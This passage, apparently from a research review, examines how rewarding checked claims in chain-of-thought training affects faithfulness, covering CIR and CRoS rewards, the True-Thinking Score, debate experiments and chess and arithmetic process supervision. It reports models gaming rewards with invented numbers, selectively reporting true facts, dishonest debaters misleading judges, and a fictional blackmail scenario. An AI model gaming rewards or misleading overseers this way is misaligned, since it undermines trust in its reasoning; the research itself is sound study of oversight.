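
In one sample chain from the CIR-trained model, the task is to find the fewest swaps that turn a string of 0s and 1s into an alternating one. The model says it will fill in two lists, enters numbers such as 992, 210 and 689 without showing any calculation, and reads off the answer 557. An answer taken from invented numbers depends heavily on the text, and the formula adds the CIR reward even when the answer is wrong. A claim checker could catch the invented numbers, but not a chain that lists true, unhelpful facts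 and leaves the decisive step for the last line.

SR has a different weakness, because a model could earn it by repeating the question in its reasoning, so that the second model no longer needs to see the question. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. Deleting only the exact words of the answer can also leave a description of the answer in the reasoning. For example, it would remove "the Columbia" but not "the river that passes The Dalles".

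In *CRoS*, a different group, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), tried these rewards on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and found clearer signs of gaming. With the CIR reward, the average chain of thought was 316 tokens long, compared with 1,890 under outcome reward alone. A judge model rated 31% of the steps as informative, down from 52%, and found that 30% of the chains explicitly derived their answer. The researchers gave the extra reward only for correct answers, so wrong guesses cannot have earned it directly.

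They also showed how much position affects an older test, which cuts the chain and checks whether the answer changes. They inserted one sentence that gave away the answer and changed nothing else. The score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where they put the sentence.

The two groups' results are hard to reconcile fully. In the first study, the chains had often shrunk to a vague sentence or two under outcome reward, so there may have been little left to remove. In the second study, the effect on accuracy varied with the training data. CIR reward led to lower accuracy than outcome reward after training on two kinds of puzzle, but higher accuracy after training on only one of them (43.4% against 39.2%).

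The second group's own reward, CRoS, shuffles the steps instead of removing them. A frozen copy of the original model gives the log-probability ℓ of the answer after the original chain *s* and after *M* shuffled versions of it, and the score is the drop:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

The table compares this with other rewards, each added to the outcome reward. "Inserted mistakes" puts an error into one step, lets the model continue, and rewards the model if the answer changes. The third column shows how often, when a planted hint led the model to a wrong answer, the reasoning cited the hint as a reason for the answer. A higher sycophancy score is worse.

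| Extra reward | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| SR | 43.8% | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| Inserted mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Shuffled steps | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

Rewarding sensitivity to mistakes predictably made self-correction less common, since a model that corrects its errors receives less reward. The share of chains containing a self-correction fell from 18% to 12%. Shuffling avoided this and gave the best accuracy, but the model became more sycophantic and less willing to decline questions it couldn't answer. *CRoS* suggests that a model that relies more on its reasoning is also more easily influenced by whatever that reasoning contains.

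Shuffling is a poor test for many checked claims, though. The flows of the Ohio and the Columbia can appear in either order, so a model could depend on both figures and do just as well when their order is reversed.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues score individual steps, which is closer to what a developer needs to know about a checked claim. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) compares four forced answers for each step:

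1. Leave the step and everything before it as written, and record the probability of the model's final answer.
2. Change the numbers in the step only.
3. Change the numbers in the earlier steps only.
4. Change both.

The difference between 1 and 2 shows whether the answer needs the step when the rest of the reasoning is sound. The difference between 3 and 4 shows whether the step can support the answer when the rest is not. TTS is the average size of the two differences:

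$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|P_1 - P_2| + |P_3 - P_4|\big)$$

This handles the redundant river figures better than a single edit does. Suppose the model has already added 73,000 to 189,000, and the step under test quotes 262,000 directly. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| | Quoted figure intact | Quoted figure changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
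| Earlier steps changed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first row alone would make the quotation look like decoration, but its TTS is 0.305.

The current version of the paper covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is 0.005 or less, which means the edits changed the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B met that definition, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not consistently. In a smaller model's solutions to harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

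Intermediate calculations made up most of the low-scoring steps. This complicates reward schemes, because calculations are among the easiest claims to check. A developer who rewards every correct calculation may be rewarding mostly steps the model doesn't need.

The scores do predict which steps matter to the model's accuracy. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 chains shortened by removing low-scoring steps. Its average reasoning on competition problems fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

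The exact percentages deserve less confidence. The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.005, and another of their experiments suggests that steps scoring up to 0.03 may have just as little effect. The edits change a number by at most 3, which can ruin a small sum but can't change which river is larger when the flow is 262,000. A model could depend completely on that figure and the test would still classify it as decorative. For steps without numbers, the researchers delete the whole step, which is a much larger change.

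TTS also does not distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones, so a mistake that misleads the model counts as true thinking. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and focused on mathematics. TTS identifies steps that affect the answer, but a developer has to check separately that those steps are true and relevant.

### What intervention tests miss

An unchanged answer doesn't always mean the model ignored the claim. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it, and let the model continue. The model could follow the error, silently carry on with the right value, or notice the error and correct it. The last two both lead to the original answer, but a model that corrects a figure has clearly read it. These two cases were hard to tell apart. Depending on how its instructions were worded, a judge model labelled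 between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that did not follow the error as silently ignoring it.

The river test can make an anchor look like decoration. If someone changes the Columbia's flow in the reasoning but leaves the original table in the prompt, the model may reread the original figure there. The answer then stays the same because the model relies on the figure.

The results also depend on how hard the task is for the model. In Jia and Mu's experiments with Gemma-2-9B, errors carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the arithmetic tests used altered numbers and the others used misleading sentences. But altered numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic, so difficulty explains much of the gap. A claim that looks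 like decoration on an easy question may be an anchor on a hard one, so a developer should test on questions that the model can't answer without reasoning.

Edited text can also be so out of place that the model ignores it. Macar and colleagues tried to steer models away from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had almost no effect. The researchers then had the model generate many continuations from the same point and chose those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail. Tests that rely on artificial edits may therefore overstate how much reasoning is decoration, although these scenarios are very different from arithmetic.

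Removing a claim is difficult because the model may generate it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared before measuring the effect. All types of sentence in the blackmail scenario had seemed about equally important before this correction, but afterwards sentences that formed a plan stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

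Du and colleagues compare a step with what the model would otherwise have written, which can hide a necessary claim for the same reason. In their example, a model evaluating a logical expression must work out each part correctly. If it would do so in every continuation, writing down one part does not raise its chance of success, so the step's measured effect is zero even though it is logically necessary. Looking up the right flow would also have no measured effect in a well-trained model that always does so.

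Small effects can also add up. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with the opening sentences of each chain, adding a few more at a time. The model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer as they added sentences, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Selective reporting could work the same way, with each true fact shifting the answer too little for a test of single claims to detect.

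Judge models have had limited success at reading the reasoning and picking out the claims that matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on steps they had already sorted by whether the model could reach the right answer without them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified at most 60% correctly, when guessing would get half. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations reached at least 80%. Du and colleagues found that judges spotted influential steps more often than chance but fell far short of the best score their measurements allowed. Training a judge helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones, and reward schemes mostly depend on recognising the steps that lead to right ones.

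## Why checking some claims might or might not improve the rest

A developer who rewards checked claims hopes that training will teach the model to base the rest of its reasoning on those claims, not merely include them. The argument for expecting this is that reasoning that starts from true facts has fewer places to go wrong, that a model that learns to be accurate in the checked steps may become more accurate in the unchecked ones, and that a false conclusion is harder to reach when every stated fact is true.

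### Fewer places to go wrong

Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, and each step is independently right with probability 0.95. All ten are right in 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of responses. If checking ensures that six of the steps are right, only the other four can fail, and the figure rises to 0.95⁴ = 81.5%. Training on the checked steps may also improve or worsen the unchecked ones.

| | Six checkable steps | Four other steps | All ten right |
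|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 59.9% |
| Checking, other steps unchanged | 1 | 0.95 | 81.5% |
| Checking, other steps improve | 1 | 0.97 | 88.5% |
| Checking, other steps get worse | 1 | 0.85 | 52.2% |

In the last row, the model does worse than it would with no checking. If an answer needs *n* steps and *m* of them go unchecked, checking helps only while each unchecked step's probability of being right stays above *p*^(*n*/*m*), where *p* is the original probability. Here the threshold is 0.95^2.5, or about 0.88. If the developer could check nine of the ten steps, the probability for the last one could fall to 0.60 before the chain did worse than with no checking. With only two steps checked, a fall from 0.95 to 0.938 would cancel the benefit. Checking more steps therefore increases the possible gain and lets the remaining steps become less reliable before the benefit is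 lost.

Most of the assumptions behind these figures make checking look better than it is. One is that all ten steps start out equally reliable, when checkable steps are often the easy ones, such as sums. If the six checkable steps were already right 99% of the time and the other four only 88% of the time, perfect checking would raise the chance of getting all ten right from 56.5% to 60.0%. However, facts are sometimes the less reliable part. In the experiments of Chen, Asai and colleagues, most of the claims in a small model's long answers were false before training.

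Checking also does not make a step certain. In those experiments, more than a third of the claims were still false after training. Even a perfect checker tests only whether a claim is true, and a true claim can still be the wrong one for the problem, such as a correct sum of the wrong numbers. If half the errors in the checkable steps are of this kind, checking raises each step's chance of being right from 0.95 to only 0.975. The whole chain is then right 70.0% of the time, instead of the 81.5% expected if checked steps were certain.

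The steps may also not be independent. Suppose the model misreads the question in 5% of cases and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise gets everything right. The whole chain is right 95% of the time with or without checking, because the four unchecked steps still fail in the same 5% of cases. But if a false fact causes errors in later steps, correcting it also repairs those steps, and the calculation understates the benefit.

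Finally, the calculation assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and two errors can cancel out, so correct answers are more common than error-free reasoning. Checking helps less if the model would have corrected some of the errors anyway.

### Whether accuracy carries over

The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 in the table is invented, but economists have a standard explanation for why a similar drop could happen. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to shift time from curiosity, creative thinking and writing to the basic skills that are tested.

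In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some random error, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school chooses a payment α for each unit of measured performance. If the teacher does some of both, the best payment is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ measure how much the school values a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The *C* terms describe the teacher's cost of effort. The important one, *C*₁₂, measures how much extra work on basic skills raises the cost of extra work on thinking skills. It is positive if the two compete for the teacher's attention and negative if they help each other. Finally, *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the test.

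Suppose the test is perfect, so σ² is 0 and the denominator is 1, and let *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best payment is 1, the full value of the measured work. It falls to 0.5 if they compete (*C*₁₂ = 0.5) and rises to 1.5 if they help each other (*C*₁₂ = −0.5). If they compete and thinking skills are worth three times as much (*B*₂ = 3), the best payment is −0.5, so the school should penalise high scores. Improving the test can't fix this, because the problem comes from the unmeasured task.

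Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case where the best bonus for measured work is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. If effort spent on finishing on time comes entirely at the expense of those qualities, any bonus for punctuality moves all the builder's effort to finishing on time. A fixed fee works better, provided the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

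In these terms, accuracy carries over if *C*₁₂ is negative. There is some reason to think it is, since a model that reads the river tables closely enough to copy the right flow is also more likely to notice where the gauge stands. But the tasks can also compete. A language model doesn't get tired, so they must compete for something other than energy, such as space in a response with a length limit. The scoring rule can also make them compete, when unchecked sentences dilute the claim score.

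*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI alignment and describes the structure of the performance measure there as unusually transparent. A developer can read the reward formula and see which kinds of step earn nothing, whereas a school can only guess how teachers will respond to a test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly train one model to find facts, with a reward for accuracy, and another to draw conclusions from them. The reward for facts could not then lead the second model to neglect reasoning, but it also could not teach that model good habits.

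The best argument for carry-over, which doesn't depend on habits, comes from *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed a simplified model that chooses one of several fixed operations at each step and is rewarded only for the final answer. They proved that training makes a choice more likely when the success rate is higher with that choice than without it. If the model is poor at the other steps, a good choice may not lead to the right answer often enough for the model to learn it.

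Checking facts could help with this problem by removing other causes of failure, but only if the answer is also checked. In the ten-step example, a sound inference leads to a fully correct chain 63% of the time (0.95⁹), because the nine other steps also have to be right. If checking makes six of those steps certain, the figure rises to 86% (0.95³). If bad inferences succeed no more often than before, the reward for the answer then favours the sound inference more strongly, which improves the unchecked step.

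### Selective reporting

A valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so if every stated fact is true and the conclusion is still false, the inference is wrong. Knowing this narrows down where to look for the error, but it doesn't make the error less likely. In the rivers example, the wrong answer for 1941–70 came from two accurate gauge readings.

A model can also earn the reward through selective reporting, by choosing which true facts to state. To argue for the Ohio, it leaves out the 73,000 cubic feet per second that the Columbia gains downstream. A rule that removes irrelevant claims would catch padding but not selective reporting, because the problem is that relevant facts are missing.

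The reply is that a false conclusion gets harder to defend as a response includes more of the relevant facts. Few readers would accept "the Ohio" as the answer if the response also gave the extra 73,000. Two economists worked out when someone who can't lie will reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or be vague, but can't say anything false. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if it is low.

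Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesperson with several pieces of data about a product, as long as the buyer can detect that the salesperson is withholding something. Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In equilibrium, the salesperson reports the most favourable items, up to the buyer's limit. The buyer expects this and assumes that every missing item is no better than the worst one reported, so the buyer loses information but is not fooled.

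Most schemes that reward checked claims don't meet the conditions for full disclosure:

| Condition | Seller and buyer | Model and claim checker |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker can't lie | Buyers can verify statements after the sale | Holds as far as the checker is reliable |
| The listener knows what the speaker knows | The buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples | Usually fails, although a log of an agent's searches helps |
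| Silence counts against the speaker | The buyer assumes the worst | Fails if the checker scores only the claims that appear |
| There is room for every relevant fact | A number on a label is enough | Fails for complicated questions and short responses |
| The listener knows what the speaker wants | The seller wants a higher price | Often unclear, because the favoured answer varies by question |

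The third condition is the easiest for a developer to change. If a question calls for particular facts, the checker can withhold credit when one is missing, as Xu and colleagues do with missing evidence. In the rivers example, a developer could require the flow at each mouth and the years it covers. Leaving out the Columbia's extra flow would then reduce the model's reward.

### True pixels, wrong digit

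Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ran an experiment in which two players could choose which evidence to show a judge but could not falsify it. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only four or six pixels. The researchers had trained it on bright pixels picked at random from each image. Both players could see the whole digit, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

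In the main version, both players named a digit at the start, and the judge chose the one it rated more likely. In a harder version, the dishonest player did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

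In the last column, the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten, which could inflate the results, but an image counted as a success only if the honest player beat all nine wrong digits in separate games. Commitment made a large difference because a dishonest player who had named a digit could not switch to another as the evidence came in. A model that has to state its answer before choosing its facts would be under a similar constraint, although that order also encourages post-rationalisation.

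When the dishonest player still won, the judge had usually mistaken the digit for an 8 or a 9, such as by reading a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because players could reveal only bright pixels. The honest player therefore couldn't show the judge a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. A claim checker that accepts only certain kinds of fact can likewise exclude the fact that would settle the question.

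Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels, so their figures don't show how much a player without an opponent could mislead the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested this on six sets of images. Each image was divided into 36 patches, and the judge saw four. A lone player named a category and showed the patches that made the judge most confident in it. The player was trying only to score well, not to be wrong, which is closer to a model's position in training.

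As the lone player's search for persuasive patches got stronger, the category it named was right less often. The baseline was the accuracy from averaging the judge's ratings over every possible choice of patches. With the strongest search, accuracy was 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points below this baseline, depending on the images. Having an opponent choose half the patches prevented most of this loss but did little more, with accuracy ending between 4.0 points below the baseline and 1.8 points above it.

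The results changed when the researchers trained the judge on patches the players had chosen and the correct labels. On handwritten digits, a lone player facing a judge that knew which digit the player had named was right 94.4% of the time. The best result with an opponent was 94.1%. Like Grossman's sceptical buyer, a judge that had learned how players select their evidence no longer needed an opponent. But it learned this from the correct label for every image, which a developer may not have.

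An opponent is also less useful when the evidence is an argument rather than a pixel. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, where the dishonest side builds a case so long and complicated that the honest side can't find a short rebuttal. It also reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. One found that debate did not make judges more accurate, while another, using questions from the same reading test, found that it did when the debates were longer and the judges could ask questions.

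### When to expect anchoring

Checking a few claims can be worse than checking none. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model debated questions about fictional continents, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the descriptions of the continents, but in some debates it could ask another model whether the descriptions supported a claim. The debater defending the wrong answer convinced a 70-billion-parameter judge in 1.9% of debates with no checks and 9.4% with two. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 18.6% to 26.1%.

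Most of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from picking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, confirming it, and then trusting the rest of that side's argument. The larger judge more often went wrong because the checker rejected a claim that was true or nearly true. In one case, the checker answered "no" when asked if a penalty had been paid without dispute, although the text recorded the payment and did not mention whether anyone disputed it.

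More checks seemed to help, at least with the larger judge. Its error rate fell to 5.3% with five checks, and it made no mistakes in 39 debates with 20 checks. But 39 debates are too few to show that 20 checks are better than none, since an error rate of 1.9% would produce fewer than one mistake on average. The experiment involved no training, so it shows how partial checking can mislead a reader but not how a model would respond if it were trained with partial checking as a reward.

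Anchoring is most likely when the checks cover most of the steps that the answer depends on, including those where the model tends to go wrong. Checking a high share of sentences isn't enough, because the checked sentences may be the ones that were already reliable.

The task, rather than the model, should also determine which claims appear. A fixed format or a list of required facts leaves little room for padding and makes omissions visible. But the developer then has to know in advance which facts matter, which is feasible when every question has the same structure. A developer who wrote the list for the rivers without considering where the gauges stand would reward the original mistake.

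Finally, the training has to check the answer as well. This encourages the model to use the facts and discourages selective reporting that leads to a wrong conclusion. The HotpotQA experiment by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this. Rewarding the supporting facts barely improved the model's answers until the researchers combined it with a reward for the answer.

Open-ended questions often meet none of these conditions. An essay on the causes of a war has no answer key, nobody can list in advance all the facts it needs, and many of its steps are interpretations. Partial checking is attractive here because facts are among the few things a machine can check. It may well make dates and quotations more accurate, but the case for anchoring gives little reason to expect better interpretations.

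## Claims checked by rule: chess and arithmetic

Unlike most open-ended questions, chess can meet all the conditions for anchoring. Kim and colleagues' chess scheme, verifiable process supervision, is therefore a good place to look for anchoring.

### How the chess scheme works

The model sees a position and has to find the best move. The format training used 10,000 synthetic chains of thought, each analysing the engine's top three moves. In the sample chain about taking a pawn with a rook, five parts affect the reward:

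| Claim in the sample | What the checker compares it with | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| The rook captures the pawn on f4 | The rules of chess | 1 if the piece and square are right, otherwise 0 |
| The likely continuation | Stockfish's best line | Early moves count for more than later ones |
| Black is 3.20 pawns ahead | Stockfish's evaluation | Full credit within 0.1 pawns, falling to 0 at 3 |
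| Black has an 87.03% chance of winning | Stockfish's evaluation | Full credit within 0.1 points, falling to 0 at 10 |
| Taking the pawn is the best move | The model's own win rates | 1 if the chosen move has the highest stated win rate |

Two more tests measure whether the model correctly reports that a move gives check or forces mate. A missing required claim scores 0.

The pawn score and the win rate are the same engine evaluation on two scales. For a lead of *s* pawns, the paper's formula is equivalent to

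$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.368s}}$$

Rewarding both is therefore a little like rewarding the same measurement twice in different units. This formula converts a lead of 3.20 pawns to 76.5%, so the sample's two figures don't agree.

The weights on the seven checks change during training:

$$w_k \propto e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$$

Here μₖ is a running average of the model's score on claim type *k*, and *T* controls how strongly the weights favour types with low scores. Each type starts with a weight of about 0.14. The model soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight on that type fell to the minimum of 0.05, while the weight on continuations, the hardest type, rose to 0.24. Adjusting the weights this way reduced the average win-rate error from 22.0 percentage points with fixed weights to 18.7 in models that had first trained on a million examples of the format. It helped much less in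 models that had first trained on only 10,000.

These checks leave very little reasoning unchecked. No check directly covers which moves the model analyses, or whether a win rate follows from the continuation before it. The last check in the table directly rewards the step from the win rates to the final move, which looks like the kind of inference that most schemes leave unchecked.

### Better claims, similar moves

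After the format training, Kim and colleagues trained the models on 50,000 chess puzzles, either with outcome reward alone or with both outcome reward and the claim checks. In the table, a win-rate error of 0.310 means 31 percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions where the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate. Coverage here means the share of the engine's top moves that the model considered.

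| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency | Coverage of top moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-8B, process supervision | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 | 0.441 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 | 0.226 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 | 0.385 |
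| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, process supervision | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 | 0.508 |

Outcome reward more than doubled both models' accuracy but made their stated analysis worse. Some of that decline comes from missing claims rather than false ones, because the evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. A 4-billion-parameter model still found the best move 54.6% of the time, but it ended with an error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable win rates.

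The high consistency under process supervision shows that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for. It is not evidence that checking facts improved an unchecked inference. Coverage is better evidence, because no check rewards it directly. But the Qwen model also considered 3.1 different moves on average, compared with 1.6 under outcome reward, and listing more moves could account for the whole increase in coverage.

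Process supervision hardly improved the moves themselves. Across the four models tested, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.8 percentage points compared with outcome reward. In a separate test averaged over three random seeds, the gain was larger, from 51.8% to 54.2%, so there may be a small real benefit.

This is surprising, because the model does depend on its win rates. When the researchers changed the order of the win rates in the text, the process-supervised model changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-trained model. One explanation is that the model already prefers a move when it starts writing, and gives that move the highest win rate. The consistency reward then teaches it to choose whichever move has the highest number. The win rates would pass a test of causal use, because editing them would change the move, even though writing them had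 added no information and had not improved the decision.

The models may also know too little chess for the analysis to help. After process supervision, the Qwen model's win-rate estimates were still off by 22 points on average, and it described captures correctly only 61.5% of the time. It played at about 1,700 Elo. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) reached about 2,700 with a 4-billion-parameter model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, although the two ratings may not be directly comparable. They connected a language model to a chess network so that it could use the network's internal representation of the board. They then repeatedly trained it on explanations that combined its own analyses of the positions after each candidate move.

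Kim and colleagues also had three judge models rate the written reasoning from 1 to 5. They compared process supervision with outcome reward at nearly equal accuracy, but this time the outcome-trained models had received no format training. Process supervision averaged 3.42 against 2.58 for outcome reward with Qwen, and 3.27 against 2.27 with Llama. The template probably explains much of the gap. The judges were told to favour named moves, evaluations and win rates when rating clarity, and the template supplies all of these. For relevance, meaning whether the analysis fits the position, they were told to ignore whether the numbers are accurate. The gaps in relevance were only 0.36 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

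The reasoning also seems to depend on its usual prompt. When the researchers allowed completely free-form reasoning, accuracy fell by 4.8 points after process supervision and by 4.1 points after outcome reward. The paper's table contradicts its text, which describes the drop as smaller for process supervision.

Chess reasoning can stay consistent under outcome reward, without any claim checks, if the model is first trained on suitable examples. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for its answers to several chess tasks. When they had first trained it to name the single best move, its reasoning came to contradict the moves it chose. When they had first trained it on the best sequence of four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately, its reasoning remained consistent and it performed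 about as well.

### School arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. One check was whether each written calculation was correct, and the other was whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the working.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches working |
|---|---|---|---|
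| Format only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Outcome reward, no format training | 0.760 | 0.681 | 0.647 |
| Format, then outcome reward | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Format, then calculation check | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| Format, then matching check | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Format, then both checks | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

The table shows that outcome reward slightly improved the calculations, from 0.638 to 0.658, although the abstract states that it makes them worse. The match between answer and working fell. In a second experiment, on a model without prior training in reasoning, the calculations got worse, from 0.669 to 0.618.

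The two single-check runs are the clearest sign that a reward can improve something it doesn't measure. Rewarding only the match raised correct calculations to 0.863, compared with 0.658 under outcome reward. Rewarding only the calculations kept the match at 0.817 instead of 0.621. The paper doesn't state whether these runs also rewarded right answers, but their high accuracy suggests they did.

Neither check tests whether the model chose the right calculation, which is the main inference in a word problem. Accuracy, the only indirect measure of that choice, barely changed even though the share of correct calculations rose by 25 percentage points. The model still got almost a quarter of the problems wrong. Either most of the wrong answers came from choosing the wrong calculation, or the model wasn't relying on the calculations it wrote down.

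### When the answer follows from the claims

Checked claims should matter more when a fixed rule turns them into the answer. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, studied a task of this kind. Before medical reviewers combine the results of clinical trials, they rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design distorted its results. For randomisation, the model has to answer four questions:

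1. Did the trial report how it assigned patients to groups?
2. Was the method random?
3. Could anyone have predicted the next assignment?
4. Did the groups probably differ at the start?

A decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. For instance, a trial that assigned patients alternately to treatment and placebo gets a high rating because its method was not random. The reward gives credit for naming each step correctly, for the answer at each step, and for the final rating. The model also writes a free-text explanation at each step, which no rule checks.

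The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the main test set. The F1 score gives equal weight to the three ratings, so a model can't do well just by favouring the most common one.

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.9% | 31.6 |
| Step names only | 34.4% | 32.3 |
| Step names and answers | 40.2% | 35.3 |
| Final rating only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Final rating and step names | 83.1% | 71.8 |
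| Final rating, step names and answers | 87.9% | 76.7 |

The checks raised accuracy by 6.4 points when the final rating also earned reward. Without a reward for the rating, they had little effect, as in the HotpotQA experiment by Xu and colleagues. On two other test sets, accuracy rose by only 2.1 and 3.9 points, and F1 by only 0.5 and 2.1 points.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning. Pronesti and colleagues had a much larger model write the reference answers for the steps, giving it the correct final rating and asking it to justify that rating. A reward for matching those answers could therefore partly be a second reward for reaching the right rating. However, two students who checked 20 examples by hand found 96.7% of the reference step answers correct.

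After training, the rating followed from the model's own step answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best untrained model. The paper doesn't give this figure for the model trained on the final rating alone, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the checks. The reported figures also conflict. The rating was both correct and consistent with the step answers in 75.0% of cases, so even if all the inconsistent ratings (10.5% of cases) were correct, accuracy could be at most 85.5%, but the paper reports 87.9%.

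Questions about charts have a similar structure, because the answer usually depends on values in the underlying data. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model name the chart type and reconstruct the chart's data table before reasoning towards an answer. The accompanying table compares accuracy with and without a reward for those two claims.

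| Test | Untrained, answering directly | Reasoning, no claim reward | Reasoning, claim reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 82.0% | 76.7% | 81.8% |
| PlotQA | 80.5% | 56.2% | 76.2% |
| ChartFC | 74.4% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| EvoChart | 48.7% | 38.9% | 51.7% |
| ChartQAPro | 25.7% | 17.6% | 27.7% |
| ChartBench | 66.0% | 48.1% | 65.3% |

Rewarding the claims improved accuracy on all six tests, by 5 to 20 points. However, the untrained model did better on four of them by answering without any written reasoning. The gains mostly made up for the accuracy the small model lost by writing out its reasoning.

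Better data tables probably don't explain the improvement. The full version of the method also rewards reasoning whose text resembles a reference solution. On four of the five test sets where Sinha and colleagues measured table errors, that version's tables contained more errors than the untrained model's. But the numbers in its reasoning were more often accurate. On EvoChart, the share that did not match the chart's data fell from 31% to 18%. The reward seems to have encouraged the model to read the chart more carefully.

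### Checking the inference itself

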